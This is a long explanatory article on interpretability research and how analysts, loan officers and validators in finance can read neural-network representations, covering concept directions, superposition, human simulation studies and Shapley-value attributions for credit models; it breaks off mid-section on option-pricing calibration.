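# Can People Learn to Read What AI Models Perceive? Machine Representations and Human Experts in Finance

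## What a model perceives, and who in finance has to read it

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained model gets from its input to its output. Most of the models it studies are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings are determined automatically during training. Lenders use such models to score applicants, funds use them to predict returns, and both use language models to read news and company filings. The people who act on the results rarely built the models, and having built them might not help much. Deep-learning systems can become so complex that even their developers cannot fully explain how they reach a decision, according to *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), a report from CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts. A trained model sorts its inputs by distinctions that nobody chose, and it is an open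 question how far a human expert can learn to follow them.

### From input to output

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the total, usually replacing a negative total with zero. Suppose a unit in a credit model has two inputs, the applicant's debt as a share of yearly income and the number of missed payments, with weights of 2 and 1 and a constant of −2. For an applicant who owes half a year's income and has missed two payments, the total is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 − 2 = 1. If the same applicant had missed no payments, the total would be −1 and the unit would pass on 0. The next layer does the same with the outputs of many such units, and so on until the last layer turns its inputs into a single number, here an estimated probability of default.

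Training sets weights like the 2, the 1 and the −2; nobody picks them by hand. It starts with random weights, runs the network on examples with known outcomes, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in whichever direction reduces that error. After enough repetitions, the outputs are good. Engineers choose the data, the size of the network and the measure of error, but not the steps the network takes from input to output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that in almost all cases engineers do not understand those steps either.

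Those steps can be strange. Sharkey and colleagues collect cases in which researchers looked inside a competent model and found a method few people would use. Some image models recognise elephants more by the texture of the hide than by the shape of the animal, and some identify fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding them. One small network learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) using Fourier transforms, which break a quantity into waves, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect. So a good record of right answers is weak evidence that a model draws the same distinctions as a human expert.

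An *activation* is the value that a unit, or a whole layer, takes for one particular input. A *representation* is the set of numbers inside a model that encode its input. These numbers determine which differences between inputs the model can respond to. For an applicant who owes 60% of a year's income and has missed no payments, the unit above computes 1.2 − 2 = −0.8. For an applicant who owes 10% and has missed one payment, it computes 0.2 + 1 − 2 = −0.8. The unit therefore outputs 0 for both. If every other unit in the layer also gives the two applicants equal values, and no connection skips the layer, then all later layers receive identical numbers and the model must give both applicants the same score, even if they look different to a loan officer.

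Saying that a model "perceives" means only that its state registers some differences between inputs and not others. It does not imply that the model experiences anything.

### Concepts as directions

A layer with three units turns each headline into three numbers, which we can plot as a point in three-dimensional space. If headlines about borrowers in trouble tend to lie on one side of that space, we can use an arrow pointing to that side to measure how much credit trouble the model's state registers in any headline. Such an arrow is a *concept direction*, a direction in the space of activations along which inputs with some property score high.

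Suppose the direction for "credit stress" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). We score a headline by multiplying each of its activations by the matching entry in the direction and adding the results. A headline with activations (2, 1, 0.5) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 2.0. One with activations (0.5, −0.5, 3) scores 0.3 − 0.4 + 0 = −0.1. This is close to zero even though its third unit has the largest activation in either headline, because the direction gives that unit no weight. No single unit represents credit stress in this example, because the concept is spread across the first two.

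The standard method for finding such a direction comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). An analyst gathers a set of inputs that show the concept and a set of random ones, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. A simple classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups, and the concept direction is the arrow at right angles to that boundary. The paper's examples were photographs, of which about thirty could be enough, but the method doesn't require photographs.

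The method produces a direction from any set of examples, even a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues guard against this by repeating the exercise, typically 500 times, against fresh batches of random inputs, and keeping only the concepts that give consistent results. A consistent direction can still be mislabeled. When they learned a direction from pictures tagged "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes. The direction had picked up things that tend to appear with chief executives in photographs, including business dress. A "credit stress" direction learned from 2008 headlines could pick up "bank" or "mortgage" in the same way, and the analyst who named it might not notice for years.

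A high score also doesn't show whether the model uses the concept. To test this, Kim and colleagues compute how the output would change if the activations moved slightly in the concept's direction. For a network that recognises zebras, they calculate the share of zebra photographs for which a small move towards "striped" raises the zebra score. A person who wants to rely on a model usually cares both whether it can detect a concept and whether that concept affects its output.

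The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions, but researchers disagree about how widely this is true. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the name covers a family of different claims. For example, the direction that best reads a concept off the activations need not be the one to add to the activations to produce the concept, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Some concepts also do not fit on a single direction. Language models have represented days of the week and months of the year as circles, which take two dimensions, because a straight line would put December and January at opposite ends even though they are adjacent. An analyst who looked for a single "month" direction would find part of the structure and might mistake it for the whole.

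### Why single coordinates are hard to name

Most units in large language models stand for more than one concept, so a person cannot simply go down the list and label them. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single unit that activates for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text, which no sensible label would cover together.

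The leading explanation is *superposition*, the packing of more concepts into a representation than it has coordinates. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that the number of directions *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*, so a layer with a few thousand coordinates could hold far more concepts than that if it tolerates some overlap. Overlap causes interference, meaning that when one concept is present, the scores of its neighbours move slightly too. Interference stays low as long as concepts are sparse, meaning that any one input involves only a few of them. Most headlines, for example, involve neither mergers nor Korean text.

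*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with three concepts in two dimensions. We can call the concepts credit stress, merger and rate cut. Their directions are 120° apart around a circle, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A headline about credit stress alone, at strength 2, gives the state (2, 0), which scores 2, −1 and −1 along the three directions. The units of a network commonly replace negative scores with zero, which here leaves 2, 0 and 0. These are the correct strengths of all three concepts, recovered from two numbers without loss.

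The arrangement fails when concepts occur together. Adding a merger at strength 1 to the same headline changes the state to (1.5, 0.87). The credit-stress score drops to 1.5 and the merger score is zero, so this way of reading the state misses the merger. If all three concepts occur at equal strength, they cancel to (0, 0), the same state as for a headline about none of them, and no method of reading the state can recover which concepts were present. Many usually rare things happen at once in a financial crisis, so the geometry makes this kind of loss possible then. Whether trained models actually lose information this way during a crisis is a separate empirical question.

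The example also shows the problem with reading one coordinate at a time. At strength 2, the first coordinate is 2 for credit stress and −1 for either a merger or a rate cut. Someone watching only that coordinate would see it fall for two unrelated kinds of news and could not give it an accurate name.

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained very small networks to store five artificial concepts of varying importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were all common, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent from 80% of inputs, the networks stored four, in two pairs that each pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five in a pentagon.

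Those were toy networks, and the researchers who built them say it is very unclear how much carries over to real ones. A unit can also respond to unrelated things for other reasons. If a network stores two concepts at right angles to each other but at 45° to its units' axes, every unit responds to both concepts even though the concepts don't overlap. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much of this mixing in trained models comes from superposition and how much from causes such as tilt. The cause matters for reading a model, because a tilt can be undone by choosing the same number of better axes. But when there are more concepts than coordinates, no choice of axes gives each concept its own, so a longer list is needed. A sparse autoencoder is meant to supply one. It is a second network that rewrites a representation as a long list of features, few of them active at once.

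### The models and their readers

Three kinds of model account for most of the difficulty in finance, and they differ in their inputs and in who has to interpret their outputs.

A credit-scoring model takes an application and estimates the chance of default. Older models use a handful of inputs, such as income and past arrears; CFA Institute describes deep-learning versions that also use card transactions and social media. The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the score, override it or ask for more documents, and a US lender that refuses an applicant must give specific and accurate reasons. Those reasons are hard to give if the score depends on a distinction that people have no name for. The problem is worse if the law forbids lenders to use that distinction, since a network can form a proxy for ethnicity from postcodes and shopping history even if ethnicity was never an input.

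Models for return prediction and trading produce *signals*, which are quantities used to predict returns, such as each stock's return over the past year or the tone of this week's news about the company. Traders commonly grade a signal by the *Sharpe ratio* of a portfolio built on it, which is the portfolio's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of its returns. If a fund holds the fifty stocks that a signal ranks highest and earns 10% a year on average, while safe government bills pay 4% and the fund's yearly returns have a standard deviation of 12%, the ratio is (10 − 4) / 12 = 0.5. The trader must decide how much money to put behind the signal and then, after a bad quarter, make the harder decision of whether to keep it there. The Sharpe ratio is of limited help with that decision because it measures how well the signal has performed, not what it tracks. A trader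 who knew that the signal tracked small firms' dependence on bank loans, for example, could check whether that dependence had changed.

A language model processes news and filings in small pieces of text, and for each piece it keeps a list of a few thousand numbers that every layer updates. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2025) explains that concepts spread across these numbers in overlapping patterns, so no single number has a clear meaning, which is the superposition problem again. Some users ask the model for a verdict in words, such as whether a headline is good or bad for a firm. Others feed the numbers straight into a return-prediction model. When Chen and colleagues did this with firm-level news, the raw numbers gave a portfolio with an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.67, and a version rewritten by a sparse autoencoder and labelled with economic topics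 gave 5.22. Both ratios are far above what funds usually achieve with real money, and they come from portfolios constructed on past news, but the comparison suggests that making the numbers more readable need not make them less useful.

An analyst who follows a company has to decide whether a model's reading of a filing should change her forecast. To do that, she has to judge whether the model responded to something in the business or to the filing's wording. Lenders have an interest in these models too. Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024), working at the lender Discover Financial Services, studied GPT-2 Small, an early language model that is tiny by today's standards. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, they prompted it to spot possible breaches of fair-lending law and traced which of its internal parts contributed to the answer.

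Other people never act on a single output but must judge the model as a whole. A bank's validators, who must be independent of the developers, decide whether a model is conceptually sound and suits its purpose. Supervisors at the public authorities decide whether the bank may rely on it, which can affect how much capital the bank must hold. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), reports that Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, has used machine learning in calculating its capital requirement for credit risk. When the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, first allowed banks to use internal models, it already objected to any "black box" that the bank's own staff did not understand well.

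Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find that the authorities have no agreed definition of explainability. US agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, and an engineer could in principle explain that with a page of algebra. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority defines it as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. A model does badly by the British definition whenever the distinctions it draws have no ordinary names, even if someone has described them exactly.

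Kim and colleagues describe a model's states as lying in one space, whose axes are inputs and activations, and human thinking about the same subject as lying in another, whose axes are the concepts people have. Interpreting the model means finding a mapping from the machine's space to the human one. They write that any such mapping will miss some human concepts and may also fail to explain parts of the machine's space. Some of the unexplained parts may be noise, or habits picked up from the training data. But Elhage and colleagues deliberately allow for concepts that people might not at first understand, such as a chemical structure that helps a model predict how proteins fold. A trading model might likewise contain machine-only concepts, which are useful distinctions that the model draws and people do not yet have. No mapping into existing human concepts will capture these, so the human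 space would have to grow. The question is therefore whether people can put a model's concepts into terms they already have, and whether they can also learn the concepts for which no such terms exist.

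## What would show that a person can read a model

An analyst who says she understands a model may mean that she can guess its scores, that she has a name for one of its features, or only that its last explanation made sense to her. Each claim needs its own evidence. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts a definition from Speith and colleagues under which a person understands something if she has at least one of the abilities that go with understanding it, from recognising it to designing it. This standard is lenient, so it matters which ability a study has tested.

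### Five abilities

Suppose a lender's language model reads company filings and estimates each firm's chance of default. One of its features is usually active on passages in which a bank waives a covenant, a condition that the borrower had promised to keep. An analyst could show that she can read this model in at least five ways:

1. Predicting the output. She gets a filing she hasn't seen before and writes down the probability she expects from the model.
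2. Naming a feature. She looks at ten passages on which the feature was strongly active and writes "covenant waivers".
3. Predicting where the feature will be active. She marks the sentences of a new filing on which she expects it.
4. Knowing when the model will fail. She picks out the filings for which its estimate will be badly wrong, before anyone knows which firms default.
5. Using the concept without the model. With the model switched off, she forecasts defaults better than she used to, because she now looks for waivers.

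A person can have one of these abilities without the others. If the output mostly follows a firm's debt, someone who has noticed this can do well at the first task without knowing that the feature exists. The label "credit trouble" fits all ten passages, but it is so broad that an analyst who uses it will mark half the new filing. Someone who can reproduce the model's estimate exactly still needs to know something about the firm to tell that the estimate is wrong. The fifth ability matters most for machine-only concepts, such as those that researchers extracted from the chess program AlphaZero and tried to teach to grandmasters.

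### Forward simulation

Researchers test the first ability by *forward simulation*. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) defines this as giving a person an explanation and an input and asking them to reproduce the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues apply the idea to any property that the model determines, including whether a particular unit is active, so the test also covers the third ability.

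Let x be a new input and c = f(x) the model's value for it, which could be a score, a decision or a feature's activation. The person sees x but not c, and guesses c′. If the values are categories, such as "approve" and "refuse", her score over many inputs is the share for which c′ = c. If they are amounts, her score is the average of |c − c′|, and lower is better. Neither score depends on the true outcome, so if the model gives a 4% chance of default to a firm that is plainly bankrupt, the correct guess is 4%.

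In a variant called counterfactual simulation, a person predicts how changing an input would affect the model's output. In the loan example of *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), the person sees an application, the model's decision and an explanation, then judges whether a given change to the application would lower the model's prediction. Refused applicants usually want to know something similar, such as whether a change to their application would alter the decision.

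The test has to use inputs that the person has not already seen explained. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) lists three earlier studies that used the same items to explain the model and to test the participants, who could therefore have passed from memory. Even on new inputs, a person can often match the model without understanding it. Suppose a loan model is right about 90% of applicants, and an officer who has never seen the model is also right about 90%, with unrelated mistakes. If she gives her own decisions as her predictions of the model's, she matches it whenever both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. One remedy is to choose the test cases so that the model is wrong on half of them. Her score then falls to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%, the same as guessing at random.

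In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) balanced their tests in this way, but that did not fully solve the problem. They followed an earlier framework, *ConSim* (2025), in which language models replace human participants and guess how a text classifier will label a passage. A guesser who knew the right label for every passage would have scored 50%. The language models scored above 70% on several datasets when given only a description of the task and the names of the labels, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Presumably the same difficult passages misled both. An experienced loan officer might also share a credit model's mistakes, particularly if the model learned from decisions made by people like her.

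So a test should measure how much an explanation improves a person's guesses over the ones she makes without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore runs its test in two phases. When Poché and colleagues made this comparison, explanations usually helped a little, and most where the labels were easy to confuse.

Hiding the names of the labels creates a different problem, because an explanation can score well just by revealing them. If "surgeon" becomes "Class 0", the guesser can no longer solve the task directly and has to rely on the explanation. Poché and colleagues found that a dummy explanation, which merely linked Class 0 to the word "surgeon", beat every real explanation method they tried, even though it contained no information about how the classifier worked. They recommend including a dummy like this in any test with hidden labels, to see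 how much of the score comes from giving away the answer.

### Simple models and explanations added afterwards

A person can work from a model simple enough to follow directly, such as a points system that a loan officer can memorise. Alternatively, they can work from an explanation added to a complex model afterwards, such as Shapley values, which divide an output among the model's inputs. Only the first approach makes the model itself interpretable. In the second, the person reads the explanation rather than the model, and the explanation can be inaccurate.

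Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether simple, visible models have the benefits people expect of them. Across four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression, a model that multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Participants were given a version with either two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with the coefficients either shown or hidden. Everyone priced the same apartments, and the two versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all of them, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

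In the main task, each participant first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave her own estimate of the price. The gap between her guess and the model's prediction measures forward simulation, and the gap between her estimate and that prediction measures how closely she followed it.

People who saw the two-input model with its coefficients were clearly the best at forward simulation. They also reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who saw eight inputs and no coefficients. But they followed it no more closely, even though the model's estimates were on average more accurate than participants' own.

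They did worse at knowing when it would fail. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients, including the one for bathrooms, corrected the price *less* than people who could not. The same happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to ordinary American levels. In a third, participants priced every apartment before they met the model, and those with visible coefficients then corrected its mistakes better than before. In the fourth, a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients overloaded people with information, so they did not look hard at the apartment. Consistent with this, participants who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at forward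 simulation, behind even those who saw none.

The experiments used laypeople and a very simple model, and a professional valuer might have spotted the third bathroom at once. Still, the results are a warning for anyone who validates models, because a person who can work out a score by hand may not notice an applicant whom the model shouldn't be scoring.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation given after a model's decision may not describe what the model did. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) distinguishes faithful explanations, which accurately reflect the model's decision process, from plausible ones, which sound reasonable to people. This is the usual distinction, and it goes back to Jacovi and Goldberg. If a credit model refuses an applicant because of her postcode, an explanation that her debts are high for her income is plausible but unfaithful,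 while a faithful explanation would cite her postcode. An explanation can also be faithful to a bad decision, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, so a model's mistake does not show that its explanation was false.

Trust is a poor test of whether a person can read a model, because people may trust an explanation just because it sounds plausible. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites experiments in which people found a language model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even when the answer was wrong. Yet in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), such explanations improved other models' predictions of what the explaining model would do by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. An explanation can be informative and still persuade people of more than it should, so researchers have to measure informativeness and persuasiveness separately.

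Faithfulness is hard to measure directly because nobody knows the true explanation for what a complex model does. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by simulating the model. They showed 200 people charts of wandering lines, similar to price charts, each with one planted peak or valley that was hard to tell apart from the random bumps around it. The simulated AI labelled the chart A if the planted shape was a peak and B if it was a valley. Shading showed which stretch of the chart the AI had relied on, but not what to look for there. In some groups the shading covered the planted shape exactly, and in others the researchers shifted it so that the overlap was only 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback and then predicted the AI's label for 20 new ones.

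With exact shading, average accuracy was 69%, against 50% for guessing. With an overlap of 85%, it was 63%, a drop that could have been due to chance. At 70% and 55%, it was close to guessing, so below some level of overlap, an explanation that was mostly right was nearly useless. The 51 people with exact shading fell into two quite different groups. Twenty-three predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels correctly, and many of the rest were near chance. A large share of educated adults therefore could not predict a one-rule model even with a perfectly faithful explanation.

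Some people learned to predict the AI's answers but did not name the pattern it used, even though the task had only one rule and two answers. Of the 23 who succeeded, only 12 named the peaks and valleys when Baer and colleagues asked what the pattern was. Nine described another pattern, such as the overall trend, and two reported none. Some may have known the rule but struggled to put an abstract shape into words. Others may have learned to match shapes under the shading to labels without understanding what the AI was doing.

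Participants' sense of understanding was a poor guide to their accuracy. With exact shading, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With an overlap of 55%, where most were close to guessing, 37% still agreed. Averaged over the four groups, none of the five self-ratings had a correlation with accuracy above 0.24. *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski, 2020) reports an older and much smaller study, a survey of 43 users of automated modelling tools. Feeling able to make sense of a result was statistically distinct from feeling able to explain how the system had produced it, and the correlation between the two was only 0.33. An analyst can honestly say that a result makes sense to her and leave her manager believing that she also feels able to explain how the system produced it.

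### Which features people can read

Forward simulation of an output shows little about the features inside a model. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested the second and third abilities on six vision transformers, which are image models of the same general design as modern language models. Two were supervised, meaning they learned from images with category labels. The other four were foundation models, which learn from very large collections without such labels and can be used for many purposes. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text.

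Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split each model's last representation into features, and picked the ones that mattered most to its predictions on a fixed set of 559 photographs. For each feature, participants saw an artificial image and nine photographs that activated it strongly, with heatmaps of where in each photograph it was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, or described it in a few words and rated their confidence. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people.

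| Model | Training | Click score (chance = 50) | Agreement between people's descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | supervised | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | supervised | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | foundation | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | foundation | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | foundation | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | foundation | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

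All four foundation models were less readable than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. The smaller supervised model was only slightly ahead of the best foundation models on clicks. DINOv2 came last on both measures in the table, yet people were most confident when reading its features.

The click task was a response to a problem with baselines in earlier studies, which had asked people to choose which of two images activated a unit. Colin and colleagues repeated that test with example images that contained almost no information about the unit, and people chose correctly 60% of the time for one model and 54% for another, by elimination. When they measured each model's score relative to its own baseline, the ranking of the two models reversed.

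Across six models, none of the correlations between the readability of features and performance on three standard vision tasks was statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and readability are unrelated, but six models are too few to establish that. On two of the tasks, classification and segmentation, every correlation was negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. With so few models, a real trade-off could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

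Two properties did predict readability. The stronger predictor was locality, the degree to which a feature is active in only one small part of an image. Its correlations with the three measures of readability ranged from 0.82 to 0.99. The other was agreement with people about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass, with correlations of about 0.85 on one dataset and weaker ones on another. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as those between two species of butterfly, did not predict readability. Six models are too few to tell whether locality and broad agreement matter separately or tend to occur together. The study also looked only at the last layer, and the heatmaps it treated as the correct locations are themselves estimates, though a second way of computing them gave broadly the same order.

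In a model that reads filings, the closest equivalent of a local feature would be one that activates on a single clause rather than one that tracks the tone of the whole document. If Colin and colleagues' result carries over to text, analysts should find the clause feature much easier to learn. This is a guess for now, because they tested neither text nor experts.

### A network with every weight published

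People might read models better if they could see everything inside them. Jane Street, a trading firm whose researchers sometimes have to interpret their own complex models, published a puzzle that loosely tests this. Solvers received a neural network with all its weights and had to work out what it did. The network output 0 for almost any text they typed in.

Agreement with a model's outputs doesn't by itself show that a person can read the model. Here, a person who answered "0" every time would have predicted the network almost perfectly without understanding it.

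The firm tells the story of one solver, a university student named Alex. He started at the end of the network, and got somewhere. The weights were all whole numbers, which training would hardly ever produce, so someone must have set them by hand. The last two layers compared sixteen numbers from the earlier layers with sixteen stored ones. For each pair, with v the incoming number and x the stored one, they computed

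max(0, v − x − 1) − 2 × max(0, v − x) + max(0, v − x + 1),

which is 1 if v equals x and 0 for any other whole number. The final unit added the sixteen results and subtracted 15, so it output 1 only if all sixteen matched. Alex now understood the lock, but the thousands of layers that produced the incoming numbers were still a mystery.

Many of the network's units only copied a value forward, so he merged them with their neighbours. This and other reductions cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000 without changing what the network computed. He then gave the problem to solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a long list of conditions, but they could not solve it. After days of work he had a smaller, exactly equivalent description of the network, but he still could not say what the network was.

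Alex got further by thinking about the person who had made the puzzle. A good puzzle would need a function that nobody could simply run backwards, and the standard examples are hash functions, which scramble any text into a number of fixed length. The network's layer sizes repeated in 32 identical blocks, so Alex asked ChatGPT whether any common hash function worked in 32 blocks, and learned that most do. He ran some texts through the network and several hash functions, and the network's outputs matched those of one called md5.

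After that he had most of the five abilities. He could calculate what the second-to-last layer would contain for a new text, and he matched ranges of units to the variables in the md5 algorithm. He could also say that the network would depart from true md5 on inputs longer than 32 characters, and he traced the fault to the first seven layers, where the network stored the length of the text incorrectly. Jane Street's designers had not known about this bug. Finally, he could search for the answer with ordinary md5 code instead of the network. The answer was two English words, which he found once he had a long enough word list.

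Alex's guess came from a concept he could look up, the hash function, and from his belief that a person had designed the puzzle to be solvable. Full access to the weights let him check the guess. A solver who had never heard of hash functions could have made the same reductions without recognizing what the remaining 75,000 nodes were. With enough time, that solver might have worked out the procedure step by step, so the story does not prove that a prior concept is necessary. The story also describes only one person's route, and it comes from the firm that set the puzzle.

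Alex's result is even weaker evidence about trained networks. His reductions were exact because the weights were whole numbers, which a trained credit model's weights are not. A trained model may also represent several concepts with the same units, and it has no designer whose intentions a validator could guess. The most important difference is that md5 has a published definition, while the distinctions in a trained model may match nothing anyone has written down. The small network that learned clock arithmetic is a closer comparison, since training set its weights. But the researchers who worked out its method also recognised something they already knew, the Fourier transform.

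## Explaining an output by its inputs: credit decisions and pricing models

An applicant who is refused a loan usually wants to know which of her details counted against her. The most common explanation tools in finance give an *attribution*, which divides one output among the inputs that produced it. An attribution relates the model's inputs to its output without describing the model's internal representation, so a loan officer can read one without knowing what a layer is. But quite different models can produce the same attribution.

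### Dividing a score among its inputs

The best-known method comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how a group of players should divide what they earn together when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. To apply his answer to a model, we treat the model's inputs as the players. The amount to divide is the difference between the model's output for an applicant and its output for a baseline.

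Suppose a model puts the default risk of a baseline applicant, with low card use and no missed payments, at 10%. High card use alone raises the risk to 16%, and a missed payment alone raises it to 20%. An applicant with both has a risk of 40%, which is 30 percentage points above the baseline. We want to know how many of those points are due to her card use.

How much each input adds to the predicted risk depends on the order in which we add them. If we add card use first, the risk goes from 10% to 16%, a rise of 6 points. If we add it after the missed payment, the risk goes from 20% to 40%, a rise of 20 points. An input's *Shapley value* is the average of its contributions over all possible orders, which for card use is (6 + 20) / 2 = 13 points. The missed payment adds 10 points when it comes first and 24 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 17 points. The two values add up to 30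 points, the total rise from 10% to 40%.

For M inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output when we know only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs it is always ½.

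Shapley values are the only way to divide the gap among the inputs that has four properties most people would want. The values add up to the whole gap. An input that never changes the output gets zero, and two inputs that always have the same effect get the same amount. If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs. Calculating the values exactly takes a lot of computation because the number of sets of inputs doubles with each extra input. A model with 20 inputs has about a million sets, so software estimates the values instead. The most popular family of these estimates is called SHAP.

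### Two models with the same explanation

A second lender's model gives the same risks to the baseline applicant and to the applicant with both problems, but different risks in between:

| Applicant | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Low card use, no missed payment | 10% | 10% |
| High card use only | 16% | 23% |
| Missed payment only | 20% | 27% |
| Both | 40% | 40% |

The second model is additive. Card use always adds 13 points and a missed payment always adds 17, so its Shapley values are 13 and 17, the same as the first model's. But the first model contains an *interaction*. Card use alone adds 6 points and a missed payment alone adds 10, and having both adds another 14. The Shapley method splits those 14 points equally, giving 6 + 7 = 13 and 10 + 7 = 17, and the reader cannot see that it did so.

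Suppose both lenders refuse anyone whose estimate is above 25%. If the applicant pays down her cards, her estimate falls to 20% at the first lender, which approves the loan, but only to 27% at the second, which refuses it. Both lenders gave her the same correct attributions, but she could not have learned from them whether paying down her cards, the only change she can still make, would get her the loan. Some software can report interactions separately, but a model with 20 inputs has 190 possible pairwise interactions, plus those among three or more inputs.

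### Correlated inputs and rival methods

A model can't run with inputs missing, so defining v(S) requires choosing values to replace them. The example above used the baseline applicant's values. SHAP instead averages the model's output over many possible values of the missing inputs, and the choice of those values matters when inputs are correlated.

Suppose a model starts from 10%, adds 20 points for a missed payment and ignores card use. Half of the lender's past applicants missed a payment, and exactly those applicants had high card use. The average output is therefore 20%. An applicant with both problems gets 30%, which leaves 10 points above the average to divide between the two inputs.

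One option is to fill in the missing input from all past applicants. If we know only her card use, the expected output is still 20%, and it rises to 30% when we learn of the missed payment, so card use gets 0 points and the missed payment gets 10. The other option is to fill in the missing input only from past applicants who match her on the input we know. High card use then implies a missed payment, so either fact alone raises the expected output to 30%, and each input gets 5 points.

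The first answer describes what the model computes, and the second describes what can be inferred about the output from each input. A lender who used the second would tell the applicant that card use accounted for half of her high score, even though changing it would have made no difference. The first requires running the model on people with high card use and no missed payments, and no such person exists in the data. That is harmless here because the model ignores card use, but a neural network can produce strange outputs for combinations absent from its training data, and those outputs affect the attribution. The first answer can also make a biased model look unbiased, because it attributes nothing to ethnicity if the model uses postcode as a stand-in.

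*Interpretability in deep learning for finance* (Brigo, Huang and colleagues, 2021) explains that SHAP's usual shortcuts assume the inputs are independent, which amounts to the first option. A further shortcut assumes that the model is linear and replaces each missing input with its average.

Other attribution methods don't average over orders. We could measure card use by removing it from the full application, which gives 20 points, or by adding it alone to the baseline, which gives 6. Together with the Shapley value of 13, this gives three defensible answers for the same applicant and model. LIME, another popular method, creates random variations of an input, runs them through the model, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to variations close to the original. Because the variations are random, two runs can give different attributions for the same output. DeepLIFT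 and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) work backwards through the layers of a network. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, and LRP is the special case in which all reference activations are zero.

Two of these methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. But knowing this doesn't help much when a credit officer has two bar charts of the same application and needs to decide which to rely on.

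### A test on option prices

One way to judge the methods is to apply them to a problem people already understand. Brigo and colleagues, one of whom worked at Intesa Sanpaolo, did this with the Heston model, a standard tool for pricing options.

A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, on a given date, its maturity. Traders often quote an option's price as an implied volatility, which is how much the share price would have to fluctuate to justify that price. Implied volatility varies with the strike, often in a U-shaped curve called the volatility smile. The Heston model accounts for the smile by letting the share's variance (its volatility squared) change randomly over time. *Calibrating* the model means finding values for its five parameters that reproduce a given set of option prices. This usually takes a slow search, but a neural network can learn to compute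 the parameters directly from the prices.

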